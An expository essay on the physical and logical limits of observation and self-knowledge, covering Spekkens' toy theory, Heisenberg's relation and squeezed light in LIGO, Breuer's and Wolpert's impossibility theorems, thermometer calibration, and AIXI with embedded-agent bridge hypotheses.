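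An observer can also know something about the future without reading any record. If it knows that a sensor is at position 0 and swaps the sensor's state with the object's, the object will then be at position 0, whatever the record shows.

### Where a ready state could come from

Nothing in the model can produce a ready state from scratch, because a reversible process can't reduce 81 possible states to 27. It can only transfer a fixed state from one system to another, for instance by swapping a used sensor with a fresh one.

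In 2024, Fankhauser and colleagues argued that an observer can see its own position and so can choose to measure only when that position has the right value. The 2026 paper withdraws this justification. With many variables, the right starting values would hardly ever occur by chance. More seriously, following the rule "measure only if my position is 0" is itself a physical process, and the laws of the model may not permit it.

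The new paper leaves the question largely open and suggests looking outside the model. One candidate is the low entropy of the early universe, the origin of ordered energy sources such as sunlight. Organisms can use sunlight to keep resetting their sensors to a standard state, which releases heat, just as erasing a memory does. The paper also suggests an evolutionary explanation, in which systems persist if their records reliably guide what they do next.

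An observer cannot prove that its sensor was ready. Gonda and colleagues call the ready state a working hypothesis that experience can support. Whatever the observer learns is conditional on that hypothesis, and they suggest that having any reliable knowledge may require giving up absolute knowledge. The supporting experience comes from other measurements, which also assume that their sensors were ready.

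### Spekkens' toy theory

The same limit to half of the variables appears in a 2004 theory by the physicist Robert Spekkens. He wanted to find out how much of quantum mechanics would follow if quantum states described an observer's incomplete knowledge rather than reality itself. He took classical particles and added a rule, the *knowledge-balance principle*, that an observer can know at most half of what there is to know about a system.

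In the version with three values, a particle has nine possible states, and no one can narrow them down to fewer than three. For example, someone may know that the position is 2 and know nothing about the momentum. If she then measures the momentum, she loses her knowledge of the position.

This theory contains many effects that people regard as typically quantum, including measurements that cannot be performed together. For systems with an odd number of levels, it reproduces all of stabiliser quantum theory, a part of quantum mechanics with a restricted set of states and operations.

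Spekkens assumed his principle. Gonda and colleagues derive it for some observers, including all those in the table whose entry is "half". This is progress, because the rule now follows from a description of how observers get their information. But the derivation still requires assuming that ready states are at most half fixed and, for learning about the past alone or the future alone, that the observer can read only half its state. Classical physics has no such rule about ready states. Cooling a classical sensor reduces its random momentum, and no classical law sets a lower limit above zero.

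The toy model doesn't derive quantum theory. Every particle in it has a definite position and momentum at all times, whatever anyone measures. Definite values can't account for all the predictions of quantum mechanics unless they depend on which other quantities someone measures at the same time. Bohmian mechanics, a deterministic theory that does reproduce those predictions, gives particles definite positions, but its wave function can't always be divided into one part for the observer and another for the object. The toy model assumes that this division is always possible.

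The model's laws are also linear, so they cover free particles, springs, constant forces and small deviations in more complicated systems, but not thresholds or switches. The model has only one observer, so it doesn't show how several observers could combine their records. The observer doesn't choose its measurements, because choosing would be another physical process, which the model leaves out.

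### Heisenberg's relation

Quantum mechanics supplies the rule about ready states that classical physics lacks. For any particle, the spreads in position and momentum satisfy

Δx Δp ≥ ħ/2,

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. If an electron's position has a spread of 10⁻¹⁰ m, about the size of an atom, its velocity has a spread of at least 580 km/s.

The uncertainty relation describes the spread of measurement results, not the disturbance a measurement causes. To test it, a physicist could prepare thousands of electrons in the same way, measure the position of half of them and the momentum of the others, and multiply the two spreads. She would measure each electron only once, so no measurement could disturb a later one.

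Werner Heisenberg first explained the uncertainty relation by disturbance, arguing that any interaction precise enough to locate a particle changes its momentum. As Fankhauser and colleagues note, this assumes that the particle had a position and a momentum before the measurement, which many interpretations of quantum mechanics deny. Whether measurement error and disturbance obey a similar relation depends on how one defines them. Masanao Ozawa showed in 2003 that their product can be smaller than ħ/2 on one definition, while other physicists have proved Heisenberg's bound for different definitions.

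The toy model's equations for measuring position also hold in quantum mechanics, but the sensor now has a spread ΔQ in position and ΔP in momentum. ΔQ makes the reading uncertain, and ΔP makes the kick uncertain. Since the sensor obeys Heisenberg's relation, the product of these two uncertainties is at least ħ/2. A quantum sensor can't have a fully fixed ready state, so it can't measure this way without an uncertain kick. The sensor's uncertainty thus explains the disturbance of the object, but this doesn't explain why the sensor is uncertain.

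### The standard quantum limit

The disturbance matters even for heavy objects if an instrument measures them precisely enough. LIGO, the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory, has detectors in Hanford, Washington, and Livingston, Louisiana. Each sends laser light along two 4 km arms and compares the light that returns from the mirrors, because a passing gravitational wave changes the difference between the arms' lengths.

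A rough calculation for one of the 40 kg mirrors shows how precisely light can track it.

1. Light that locates the mirror to within Δx makes its momentum uncertain by at least ħ/(2Δx).
2. After a time t, this has made the mirror's position uncertain by a further ħt/(2mΔx), where m is its mass.
3. If the two errors are independent, the total squared error is Δx² + (ħt/2mΔx)². It is smallest when the two terms are equal, and the total error is then √(ħt/m).

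For t = 0.01 seconds this gives 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ m, about a ten-thousandth of the width of a proton. Physicists call this minimum the *standard quantum limit*.

In the detector, the two errors come from the randomness of photons. Their uneven arrival times blur the reading, an error called shot noise, and their uneven pressure moves the mirrors. Brighter light reduces the first error and increases the second. According to *Frequency-Dependent Squeezing for Advanced LIGO* (2020), shot noise limits the detectors above about 50 Hz, and mirror motion caused by light pressure degrades their sensitivity below that.

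The standard quantum limit is less basic than Heisenberg's relation because it depends on the assumption in step 3 that the two errors are independent. *Transverse Mode Control in Quantum Enhanced Interferometers* (2023), a review of the technology, explains that a detector can beat the limit only by using quantum correlations. Some of these correlations arise naturally in the detector. Fluctuations in the light's intensity move the mirrors, which changes the light's phase, so the reading contains some information about how the light disturbed the mirrors.

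### Squeezed light in LIGO

In 1981, the American physicist Carlton Caves proposed a way to reduce the noise. Much of the quantum noise in such a detector enters through its output port, where no laser light goes in. The electromagnetic field has small random fluctuations even in empty space, and these mix with the signal. Caves showed that physicists could replace them with *squeezed* fluctuations, which are smaller than usual in one respect, such as phase, and larger in another, such as amplitude. In the toy model, this corresponds to fixing one half of the light's ready state more exactly while making the other half more uncertain.

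Physicists tested squeezing on LIGO's Hanford detector in 2011. *Enhancing the sensitivity of the LIGO gravitational wave detector* (2013) reports that it improved sensitivity between 150 and 300 Hz, an important band in which squeezing had not previously improved any gravitational-wave observatory. *Quantum correlations between the light and kilogram-mass mirrors of LIGO* (2020) describes a later measurement of both kinds of fluctuation. Squeezing lowered the noise from one by 3.3 decibels, to a little under half its usual power, and raised the noise from the other by 7.7 decibels, to almost six times its usual power.

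This extra noise causes problems at low frequencies. Light with a steadier phase has a less steady amplitude, so it disturbs the mirrors more. The detector needs a steady phase at high frequencies and a steady amplitude at low ones. A *filter cavity*, in which light bounces between mirrors before entering the detector, can provide both by changing which property is squeezed at each frequency. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology demonstrated the effect at 30 Hz with a 16 m cavity, and LIGO later built a 300 m one at each detector.

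With these cavities, squeezing reached 5.8 decibels at Livingston and 4.6 at Hanford in the first part of the observing run that began in May 2023, according to *GWTC-5.0* (2026), which introduces the latest catalogue of gravitational-wave signals. The previous run had achieved 2 to 3 decibels. A reduction of 5.8 decibels nearly halves the size of the fluctuations. In 2024, members of the collaboration reported in *Science* that they had squeezed a detector's quantum noise below the standard quantum limit (cited in *Bidirectional Internal Squeezing for Gravitational-Wave Detectors*, 2026). This result is consistent with Heisenberg's relation because the squeezed light obeys it.

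Squeezing was only one reason the detectors improved. *All-sky search for short gravitational-wave bursts* (2025) attributes the gain at high frequencies mainly to stronger lasers, and the gain at low frequencies to squeezing and the removal of other noise. Some of the other noise is still a problem. *LIGO Detector Characterization in the Second and Third Parts* (Glanzer, Helmling-Cornell and colleagues, 2026) describes work on vibrations, electrical interference and short bursts of noise, and reports that neither detector regained its earlier sensitivity after a break for repairs in 2025. Livingston could typically detect a merger of two neutron stars out to 159 megaparsecs (about 520 million light years) in the middle part of the run, but only out to 147 megaparsecs in the last part.

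Losing light limits how much squeezing can reduce noise. When the optics absorb or scatter some of the squeezed light, ordinary fluctuations take its place. If a tenth of the light is lost, the noise power can't fall below a tenth of its usual level, however strongly the light was squeezed. By the same rule, Livingston's noise reduction of 5.8 decibels implies that it lost at most about 26% of its squeezed light.

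## Why no part of the world can record the whole of it

Even an observer whose sensors had no noise and disturbed nothing would be smaller than the world that contains it. Consider a hypothetical world of ten bits, each 0 or 1, in which three of the bits make up the observer. The world has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states, but the observer has only 2³ = 8, so it can hold eight different records. Each record is therefore compatible with 128 states of the world on average.

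Assigning records to states differently can't lower this average. If one record stands for a single state, the other seven must cover the remaining 1,023, about 146 each. Extra memory helps, but even if the observer is made of nine bits, each record still covers two states on average. A notebook kept by the observer is also part of the world, so the same count applies to the observer and notebook together.

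The counting argument applies only to finite worlds. In an infinite set, a part can be as large as the whole. For example, there are as many even numbers as whole numbers, because each whole number can be paired with its double. If particles can be in infinitely many positions, an observer might have enough states to represent every state of the world, including its own.

### Breuer's theorem

In *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements* (1995), Thomas Breuer proved that an observer cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains it. His argument doesn't depend on counting, and the theorem holds for classical and quantum systems, whether they change deterministically or at random.

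The proof assumes that the observer's state does not determine the state of everything else. So there are at least two different states of the whole system, s and s′, in which the observer's state is the same.

1. To distinguish s from s′, the observer needs one record that means "the system is now in s" and another that means "the system is now in s′".
2. The observer is part of the system, so its record is part of the system's state. A record that means s can be correct only if the observer holds that record when the system is in s. The same goes for s′.
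3. But the observer's state is the same in s and s′, so the two records are the same.
4. One record can't have both meanings, so the observer can't distinguish s from s′.

The second step works only for the present state. A record of an earlier state doesn't have to match what the observer was like then, because the observer may have changed since. But in a finite deterministic world, the counting argument also applies to past states, since eight records can't distinguish between 1,024 earlier states.

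The American philosopher Josiah Royce described a case in which the proof's assumption would fail. He imagined a perfect map of England lying on the ground in England. The map has to include itself, so it contains a smaller map, which contains a smaller one, and so on forever. If some law kept the map perfect at every moment, the state of the map would determine the state of the whole country. But if a single blade of grass elsewhere can move while the map stays the same, Breuer's theorem applies.

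In quantum mechanics the assumption holds even for a pair of particles. Two entangled particles can be in any of several joint states that differ only in how measurements on the two particles correlate. Each particle on its own looks the same in all of these states. Breuer concludes that an observer cannot measure such correlations between itself and an outside system. *Quantum measurements, Information, and Dual States Representations* disputes his further claim that an observer inside a system can't tell a quantum superposition from a random mixture, even with many copies.

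The limits that Fankhauser and colleagues derived for their toy particles depend on how those particles interact, but Breuer's theorem does not assume any particular laws of motion.

### Observing one's own properties

Even an observer that ignores the rest of the world cannot learn everything about itself. People and machines often misreport their own states because some part of them fails, but this limit remains even if every part works. Aerts (2018), in *Undecidable classical properties of observers*, proves that every observer has some definite yes-or-no properties that it cannot observe perfectly. Since a state consists of all the properties that hold in it, no observer can perfectly observe its own state.

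The proof uses a diagonal argument, a method Georg Cantor made famous. For the three-bit observer, it might start with a table that has eight rows, one for each state the observer could be observing in itself, and eight columns, one for each state it could be in when it makes the observation. Each cell holds the answer the observation would give, yes or no. Reversing each answer on the diagonal from the top left corner produces a list of eight answers, which describes a property that each of the observer's states either has or lacks. This list differs from the first column in the first row, from the second column in the second row, and so on, so no column matches it and the observer cannot test for that property.

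Counting gives the same result here, because eight states have 2⁸ = 256 yes-or-no properties and the table has only eight columns. *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation* (Svozil, 2016) uses a generalised version of Cantor's theorem to suggest that no system with more than one property can express all its properties from within.

Aerts assumes that the observer always gets a definite answer and can also perform each test with yes and no swapped. The second assumption excludes cases such as a detector stuck on "yes", which is right whenever the property is present but observes nothing. The theorem doesn't rule out the observer testing many of its own properties perfectly, or a larger observer testing all of them.

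### Wolpert's inference devices

The physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert extended this kind of reasoning from self-observation to observation, prediction and memory in general. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, starts with the set of all histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow. An *inference device* is described by two functions on this set:

- The *setup function* gives the device's setup in each history, including the question it is to answer.
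- The *conclusion function* gives its answer in each history, yes or no. Each answer must occur in at least one history.

A device *infers* a quantity if, for every value the quantity can have, some setup of the device guarantees a correct answer to the question "Does the quantity have this value?" A setup guarantees a correct answer if the device answers correctly in every history in which it has that setup.

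Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, gives a minimal example with only three possible histories. If the quantity is the weather, the example looks like this:

| History | Setup | Conclusion | Sky at noon |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | "Will it be cloudy?" | Yes | Cloudy |
| b | "Will it be clear?" | No | Cloudy |
| c | "Will it be cloudy?" | No | Clear |

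The device is right in all three histories, so it infers the weather. This standard is very lenient, because the device receives the question "Will it be clear?" only in a history where the sky is cloudy, and so could answer "no" without using any data. Wolpert accepts that his definition counts such accidents as inference. This makes his impossibility results stronger, because they rule out even accidental success.

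The definition doesn't depend on how the device works, or on whether the event comes before or after the answer. The device can include the person who reads the instrument. In Wolpert's example, a scientist watches an encrypted video of a falling tree. If she can't decrypt it, she doesn't observe the fall, even though the video depends on what the tree did.

### "Is your answer no?"

Every device has a yes-or-no question that it can't be guaranteed to answer correctly. Wolpert finds one by making the device's own conclusion the quantity to infer and asking, "Is your answer no?"

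1. Suppose that some setup guarantees a correct answer.
2. If the device then concludes "yes", its answer is not "no", so "yes" is wrong.
3. If it concludes "no", its answer is "no", so it should have concluded "yes".
4. Both conclusions are wrong, so no setup guarantees a correct answer.

Wolpert compares this result to Alan Turing's proof that no computer program can decide, for every program and input, whether that program will ever stop. Wolpert's proof doesn't require the device to be a computer or to be able to refer to itself.

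The question doesn't have to mention the device. Suppose a computer in a deterministic world displays its answer at 11 o'clock. Take every state the world could be in at 11 with "yes" on the display, and work out what each becomes by noon. Before 11, ask the computer whether the world at noon will be in a state outside this resulting set. If different histories never merge, the correct answer is "yes" exactly when the computer doesn't display "yes".

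More computing power can't help, because the proof doesn't depend on how the device reaches its conclusion. It applies even to a machine that could perform infinitely many steps in a second.

Telling the device the answer doesn't help either. Suppose it is going to answer "yes" to the question "Is your answer no?" The correct answer is then "no", and someone could store this in the device's memory in advance. The device would contain the correct answer and still give the wrong one. If it used the stored answer and said "no", the correct answer would become "yes".

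The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force and the position of everything in nature at one moment, and could therefore know the future as well as the past. Wolpert concludes that no intellect inside the universe could reliably predict everything, even if the universe were deterministic. Adding a second intellect to answer the question the first cannot, and an overseer to choose between them, would not help, because the overseer and the intellects together form a single device to which the same proof applies. This limit would not apply to an intellect outside the universe.

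### Devices that infer each other

A second device can answer the question that defeats the first, but Wolpert shows that two devices can't do this for each other if someone can set them up independently, with any setup of one alongside any setup of the other. Suppose devices A and B could each infer the other's answer. Someone could then set A to answer whether B's answer is yes, and B to answer whether A's answer is no. A is right only if the two answers match, and B is right only if they differ, so they can't both be right.

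Three devices can infer each other in a circle, with the first inferring the second, the second inferring the third, and the third inferring the first. This is possible even if the setups of every two devices are independent of each other, but not if all three setups are jointly independent.

Wolpert also defines *strong inference*, in which one device can emulate another. Device A strongly infers device B if, for every setup of B and either question about B's answer, A has a setup that both puts B into that setup and guarantees a correct answer. No two devices can strongly infer each other, whether or not their setups are independent. When the number of setups is finite, counting shows why:

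1. For each setup of B, A needs at least two setups, one for asking whether B's answer is "yes" and one for asking whether it is "no". A single setup can't do both jobs, because the correct answers are opposite.
2. A setup of A that puts B into one setup can't also put it into another. A therefore has at least twice as many setups as B.
3. If B also strongly inferred A, B would have at least twice as many setups as A, which is impossible.

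Wolpert's theorem also covers infinitely many setups. It follows that a universe can contain at most one device that can emulate all the others. Wolpert jokingly includes this result in a "monotheism theorem".

All these results concern guaranteed answers, and some become much weaker if a small chance of error is acceptable. Wolpert measures accuracy on a scale where 1 means always right and 0 means no better than guessing. Alice and Bob can both score almost 1 if the contradictory pair of questions hardly ever comes up. But if each device has two equally likely setups, statistically independent of the other's, the product of their scores is at most 1/4. For instance, both could score 1/2 by always being right about one question and guessing at the other, which gives 75% correct answers on average. Accepting a small chance of error doesn't help a device with "Is your answer no?", because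 either answer is wrong.

### From inference to knowledge

In his 2017 paper, Wolpert uses inference devices to define knowledge. Under a standard definition in logic and economics, an agent knows whatever is true in every history it considers possible. This makes agents know far too much. If someone tells an agent the product of two huge prime numbers, the agent "knows" the two primes, because the product determines them. With suitable definitions, even a rock on the moon can "know" whether it is in sunlight, because sunlight affects its temperature.

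On Wolpert's account, an agent that knows something must be able to answer questions about it, which the rock can't do. He also requires more than inference. A device could infer the colour of the sky if it was only ever asked about colours the sky didn't have and correctly answered "no" each time. To know that the sky is blue, it must also be able to say "yes" to blue. Under this definition, an agent can know A, and know that A implies B, without knowing B.

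Knowledge in this sense requires inference, so the impossibility results apply to it too. Wolpert speaks of sentient agents, but his conditions concern only setups and answers, so a machine could in principle meet them without being sentient.

### Popper and MacKay on self-prediction

The philosopher Karl Popper reached similar conclusions in 1950, arguing that even in classical physics a predicting machine cannot predict all its own future states. One of his reasons was that a machine changes when it records its own state, so its description of itself is always out of date. Svozil's *Computational universes* describes Popper's argument as an early speculation prompted by the work of Turing and Kurt Gödel. Gödel had proved that any consistent set of rules for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

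The British physicist and brain researcher Donald MacKay applied a similar idea to human choices in 1960. Suppose that brains work like clockwork and a scientist correctly predicts what someone will choose. If the scientist tells that person the prediction and they believe it, the belief changes their brain, but the prediction was about their brain without that belief.

Wolpert complains that earlier arguments of this kind were informal and dealt only with prediction. He also thinks some of their claims are false, including that a prediction can't take account of its own effect on the person who hears it. Control engineers routinely allow for such effects. For example, suppose 6,000 drivers would use a bridge if there were no traffic forecast, and one driver stays away for every three cars forecast. If the radio forecasts 4,500 cars, 1,500 drivers stay away and 4,500 come, so the forecast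 is correct even though everyone heard it.

If a person is determined to do the opposite of whatever he hears, no forecast he is told can be correct. The question "Is your answer no?" puts every device in this situation, so Wolpert's criticism of the informal versions does not apply to his own proof. MacKay could also accept the bridge example, since he allowed that a scientist might find a prediction that would be correct if the person believed it. He argued that the person would still not be mistaken to reject it, because rejecting it would put his brain in a different state, which the prediction would not describe.

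The bridge forecast is a *fixed point*, a value that remains correct after its own effects, but swapping yes and no has no fixed point. William Lawvere showed that Gödel's theorem, Turing's and several well-known paradoxes all follow from one general result about fixed points. In *Epistemic Horizons*, Szangolies (2020) applies Lawvere's result to measurement, derives a limit on what anyone can know about a system, and argues that many features of quantum mechanics follow from this limit. This claim is bolder than Breuer's or Wolpert's, because their theorems also hold in classical worlds.

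### Are the unanswerable questions contrived?

Wolpert says that the limits he describes are often irrelevant in practice, because people usually want to know particular things and don't need a device that can answer everything. People who consult a weather forecast, for example, want to know about the weather and don't need to ask the forecast whether its own answer is "no".

The result about two devices is harder to dismiss, because people often try to predict each other. In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails. One wins if the coins match and the other if they differ. If each could predict the other's choice infallibly and act on it, both would win every round, which the rules make impossible. This doesn't prevent either player from predicting well most of the time.

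The observer also can't answer most yes-or-no questions about the present state of the ten-bit world. Each such question amounts to a list of the states for which the answer is "yes". There are 2¹⁰²⁴ such lists, a number with 309 digits, and the observer's eight records can settle only 256 of them. This comparison exaggerates the loss, since most of the lists are arbitrary and nobody would ask about them. But "What are the seven bits outside the observer?" is a natural question, and the observer's three bits can't hold the complete answer.

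### What a small observer can know

The theorems don't prevent an observer from knowing the laws of its world. A law such as "every bit changes once a second" is equally short in a world of ten bits and a world of ten billion. Wolpert's theorems cover only quantities that vary from one possible history to another, and in his framework the laws are the same in every history because they determine which histories are possible. His theorems don't explain how an observer could discover the laws, however.

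An observer can also know any outside fact it chooses, if the laws permit a suitable measurement. Wolpert proves that for every quantity there is some device that infers it, though the proof is mathematical and doesn't show that anyone could build the device. If the ten-bit world allows copying, the observer can copy any three of the seven outside bits into its own three. It then knows those three bits and its own, so only 16 states of the world remain possible. It can look at the other four bits later if it gives up some of its old record.

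The observer could count how many of the seven outside bits are 1 instead of copying three of them exactly. There are eight possible counts, from 0 to 7, so it can use one of its eight records for each. If it records 0 or 7, it knows every outside bit, but if it records 3, there are 35 possible arrangements. This is consistent with Breuer's theorem, which rules out distinguishing all the states of the world but not identifying a few of them.

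People rely on summaries like this all the time. The 20 g of water in the cup contain about 7 × 10²³ molecules, yet someone can judge from the temperature alone whether the water will burn her hand, though she learns almost nothing from it about where any particular molecule is.

A compressed description can also be exact, but only if the region is regular enough. The seven outside bits have 128 possible arrangements, and a three-bit code can give separate names to only eight of them. For a region of any size, a code k bits shorter than the original can cover at most one arrangement in 2ᵏ. The arrangement of a few atoms and the number of times it repeats fully describe a perfect salt crystal. If a gas has as many atoms as the crystal, their positions almost never have such a short description.

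## How an agent works out what its readings mean

To interpret a record, an observer needs some account of how the world produced it. In the easiest case, the observer already has a correct model of how the object changes and how the sensor responds.

### When the agent knows the model

Suppose a cart rolls along a straight track. Its state consists of its position x and its velocity v. Each second, x increases by v and v stays the same.

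If a sensor shows the cart at 3 m and, one second later, at 5 m, the agent can infer that the cart moves at 2 m/s, although no instrument has measured its speed. If the sensor instead measures only speed, it shows 2 m/s for as long as the cart rolls. The readings are the same whether the cart is at 3 m or 300 m, so the agent never finds out where it is.

Control engineers call a system *observable* if its readings, together with the model, eventually determine its whole state. In the standard test, which Rudolf Kálmán introduced around 1960, they write each reading in terms of the starting state and count the independent equations. This count is the *rank*.

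| Sensor | First reading | Second reading | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | x | x + v | 2 |
| Speed | v | v | 1 |

The state has two unknowns, position and speed, so the agent needs readings of rank 2 to determine both. In a linear system with n unknowns, readings after the nth never raise the rank. Two speed readings fall short of rank 2, so even a million would not reveal the position.

Observability doesn't guarantee accuracy. If each position reading is typically off by 0.1 m, two readings a second apart give the speed with an error of about 0.14 m/s. Waiting ten seconds between readings reduces the error to 0.014 m/s, provided the cart keeps a constant speed.

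The agent also needs to know how its sensor behaves. Suppose the position sensor adds an unknown constant error b to every reading. The readings are then x + b, x + v + b, x + 2v + b and so on. There are now three unknowns, x, v and b, but the rank is still 2. The agent can work out the speed v and the sum x + b, but it can't separate the position from the error, however long it watches. A single mark at a known place on the track would let it separate them.

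### Calibration without known temperatures

The first people to build thermometers had no known temperatures to check them against. The historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang calls this difficulty the problem of nomic measurement in his book *Inventing Temperature* (2004).

1. People can't observe temperature directly, so they infer it from something they can see, such as the length of a column of mercury.
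2. The inference requires a rule that connects length with temperature.
3. To test the rule, they would have to measure the length at several known temperatures.
4. They can know those temperatures only from a thermometer whose rule they have already accepted.

The obvious way to make a thermometer's scale is to mark the liquid's level at the freezing and boiling points of water and divide the distance between the marks into a hundred equal parts. This assumes that the liquid expands evenly. But when a mercury thermometer made this way shows 50 degrees, an alcohol one shows about 44 and a water one about 26. At most one can be right, and the agent can't tell which from the readings alone.

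In 1772, Jean-André De Luc, a scientist from Geneva, mixed hot and cold water to test which liquid made the most accurate thermometer. Equal amounts of water at 0 and 100 degrees should give water at 50, and of the liquids he tried, mercury came closest to the calculated values. But his calculation, like the one for the thermometer in the cup, assumes that the heat capacity of water is the same at every temperature, which can't be checked without a thermometer already known to be accurate.

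In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault found a way to test thermometers without knowing the true temperature. If a type of thermometer measures temperature correctly, all thermometers of that type must agree with one another. Regnault compared mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass. They agreed at 0 and 100 degrees, because their makers had calibrated them at those points, but at around 350 degrees they differed by several degrees. Air thermometers agreed closely, even when he filled them with air at different pressures. He therefore preferred air to mercury as a standard for high temperatures.

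Instruments that agree may still share an error. Air thermometers shared a small one, because air departs slightly from the ideal gas law. Physicists corrected it after Lord Kelvin defined temperature through the theory of heat engines, without reference to any particular substance.

Chang calls this gradual improvement *epistemic iteration*. People began with the feeling of hot and cold, which was good enough to show that a liquid rises in a tube as it gets warmer. They then used the tube to correct the feeling. Lukewarm water feels hot to a hand that has been in ice and cool to a hand that has been near a fire, but the liquid in the tube rises to the same height in both cases. Later, people used thermometers to correct the fixed points too. They found that the temperature of boiling water varies with the air pressure and even with the vessel, so instrument makers began to mark the boiling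 point in the steam above the water.

Each round relied on unproven assumptions, and in later rounds people found that some of them were false. They could find this out only because they had several kinds of instrument whose readings could conflict. An agent with a single sensor can compare its readings over time, but as the cart example shows, it won't detect an error that never changes.

### A learner that considers every program

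Regnault already knew a great deal about heat and glass. AIXI, Hutter's ideal learning agent, has only its weighted set of programs and starts without any knowledge of its world or its sensors. Let e₁, e₂ and so on be its percepts, each made up of an observation and a reward, and let the a's be its actions. The total weight of the programs that fit the first t percepts is

$$M(e_1\ldots e_t \mid a_1\ldots a_t) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p,\,a_1\ldots a_t)\,=\,e_1\ldots e_t} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

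where U is a universal computer and ℓ(p) is the length of program p in bits. AIXI's probability for the next percept is the weight of the programs that fit everything so far and also predict that percept, divided by the weight of all the programs that fit so far:

$$P(e_t) = \frac{M(e_1\ldots e_t \mid a_1\ldots a_t)}{M(e_1\ldots e_{t-1} \mid a_1\ldots a_{t-1})}$$

Suppose that only three programs fit the readings so far, with lengths of 10, 12 and 13 bits. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so their weights are in the ratio 8 : 2 : 1. If the 10-bit and 13-bit programs predict a bright image and the 12-bit program predicts a dark one, AIXI expects a bright image with probability 9/11, or about 82%. If the image turns out dark, only the 12-bit program still fits.

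The Cartesian assumption is in how the formula treats actions. A program has to generate the percepts, but it receives the actions as input from outside. It can describe a robot's arm and camera in any detail, but it never has to describe the machine that chooses the actions, because none of the data it must explain depends on that machine.

The most direct repair is to have the agent predict its actions and percepts together as one sequence. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* calls such an agent joint AIXI and finds that the repair can damage learning about the outside world. In the paper's simplest example, each percept just repeats the action before it. Ordinary AIXI learns this, but joint AIXI's predictions never settle on the right answer for a certain sequence of actions that is too irregular for any computer to generate. The agent wrongly treats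 the actions as something its programs should explain, and this distorts its beliefs about the percepts too.

The result describes a worst case, and the agent might never choose those actions. Joint AIXI's probabilities also add up to less than 1, because some programs stop producing output. Rescaling them to add up to 1 lets the agent learn every deterministic world that a computer can generate, even when an adversary picks the actions. Whether a similar result holds for worlds that involve chance is an open question.

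### Cai and the coloured tiles

Many of the programs in AIXI's sum compute both a world and the data the agent receives from it. A *bridge hypothesis* is a testable belief about how states of the world produce an agent's sensory data. Rob Bensinger, a writer on AI who worked with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, invented an agent called Cai to show how beliefs about the world and bridge hypotheses depend on each other.

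Cai sees only colours, four at a time. So far it has seen

- cyan, yellow, yellow, magenta
- cyan, yellow, yellow, yellow
- cyan, yellow, cyan, magenta
- cyan, yellow, yellow, yellow

and it wants to predict the next four. It supposes that it is the middle tile of a grid of three by three, in which every tile is white, grey or black. The four colours would then come from the tiles to its south, west, north and east. It never sees the corner tiles and can only infer them. Two hypotheses fit the data:

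| Hypothesis | Physics | Bridge |
|---|---|---|
| A | Neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades. Further rules turn some white tiles black and some black tiles white. | Black looks cyan, white looks yellow, grey looks magenta. |
| B | Neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades. Nothing else changes. | The same, except that a grey tile to the north looks cyan. |

Under A, the world has complicated laws and Cai sees it accurately. Under B, the laws are simple, but Cai misperceives one shade in one direction. The two hypotheses also differ on which tiles are in the corners and predict different colours later.

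AIXI's rule compares the total lengths. As an illustration, suppose that A takes 120 bits for its physics and 20 for its bridge, while B takes 90 and 60. The totals are 140 and 150 bits, so Cai should favour A by

2⁻¹⁴⁰ / 2⁻¹⁵⁰ = 2¹⁰ = 1,024 to 1.

Counting only the physics would favor B by about a billion to one, while counting only the bridge would favor A by about a trillion to one. Bensinger shows that an agent that ignores how complex its bridge is could believe that the universe is a single apricot, with a separate rule linking each of the apricot's atoms to some complicated experience. He also shows that an agent that insists on the simplest bridge will conclude that the world consists of objects shaped exactly like its own experiences.

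### Whether shorter hypotheses deserve more trust

An agent has to treat some hypotheses as more likely than others. There are infinitely many hypotheses, and their probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so all but a finite number must be very improbable. Only finitely many have short descriptions, so those with long descriptions must, on the whole, be improbable. It doesn't follow that a particular hypothesis with a 140-bit description is more likely than a particular one with a 150-bit description.

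The lengths also depend on the language of the programs. In a language with a convenient expression for "looks different to the north", B's bridge might take 45 bits instead of 60. B would then need 135 bits in total and would lead by 32 to 1. For pure prediction, switching languages changes the guarantees on a learner's errors only by a constant, which matters less and less as data accumulate. But Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, found that an unlucky choice of language can make AIXI, which also has to act, behave very badly. It might, for example, start out convinced that any departure from some routine leads to permanent punishment. It would then never depart from the routine, and so never get the evidence that would correct this belief.

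Cai's evidence can quickly overturn the initial odds. Both hypotheses make definite predictions, so a single colour that contradicts A eliminates it, however likely it was at first. But Cai can't distinguish every pair of hypotheses this way. It could swap "black" and "white" throughout both A's physics and its bridge, and the new hypothesis would be about as long as A and always predict the same colours. Nothing Cai sees could favour either version, though one could reasonably say that they describe the same world in different words.

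There is another reason to doubt B besides its length. If Cai is part of the grid, the bridge is a claim about Cai's own body, and physics should explain it. B's single law treats north like every other direction, so it gives no reason why grey should look different only to the north. However, one black tile is far too simple to perform Cai's computations, so both of Cai's hypotheses leave out most of its body, and the missing part might contain the explanation. Someone building a real robot would check by taking the northern sensor apart.

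### Putting the agent into the world it predicts

AIXI's notion of simplicity barely penalizes some hypotheses that a physicist would call absurd. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave an example in an interview with Daniel Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. Somebody throws a towel over an AI system's camera, and every pixel goes black. The system could now consider the hypothesis that physics is normal except when all the pixels are black, at which point a constant of nature changes. Nothing in fundamental physics singles out one camera, but for a Cartesian agent "all pixels are black" is a very short condition, so the exception adds only a few bits to the hypothesis.

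Kosoy also doubts that Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses, still has its usual justification here. The laws of physics may be short, but the rule that translates quantum fields into what a camera records is enormously complicated. An agent that describes the world from its own point of view must include that translation, so its best hypothesis is no longer simple.

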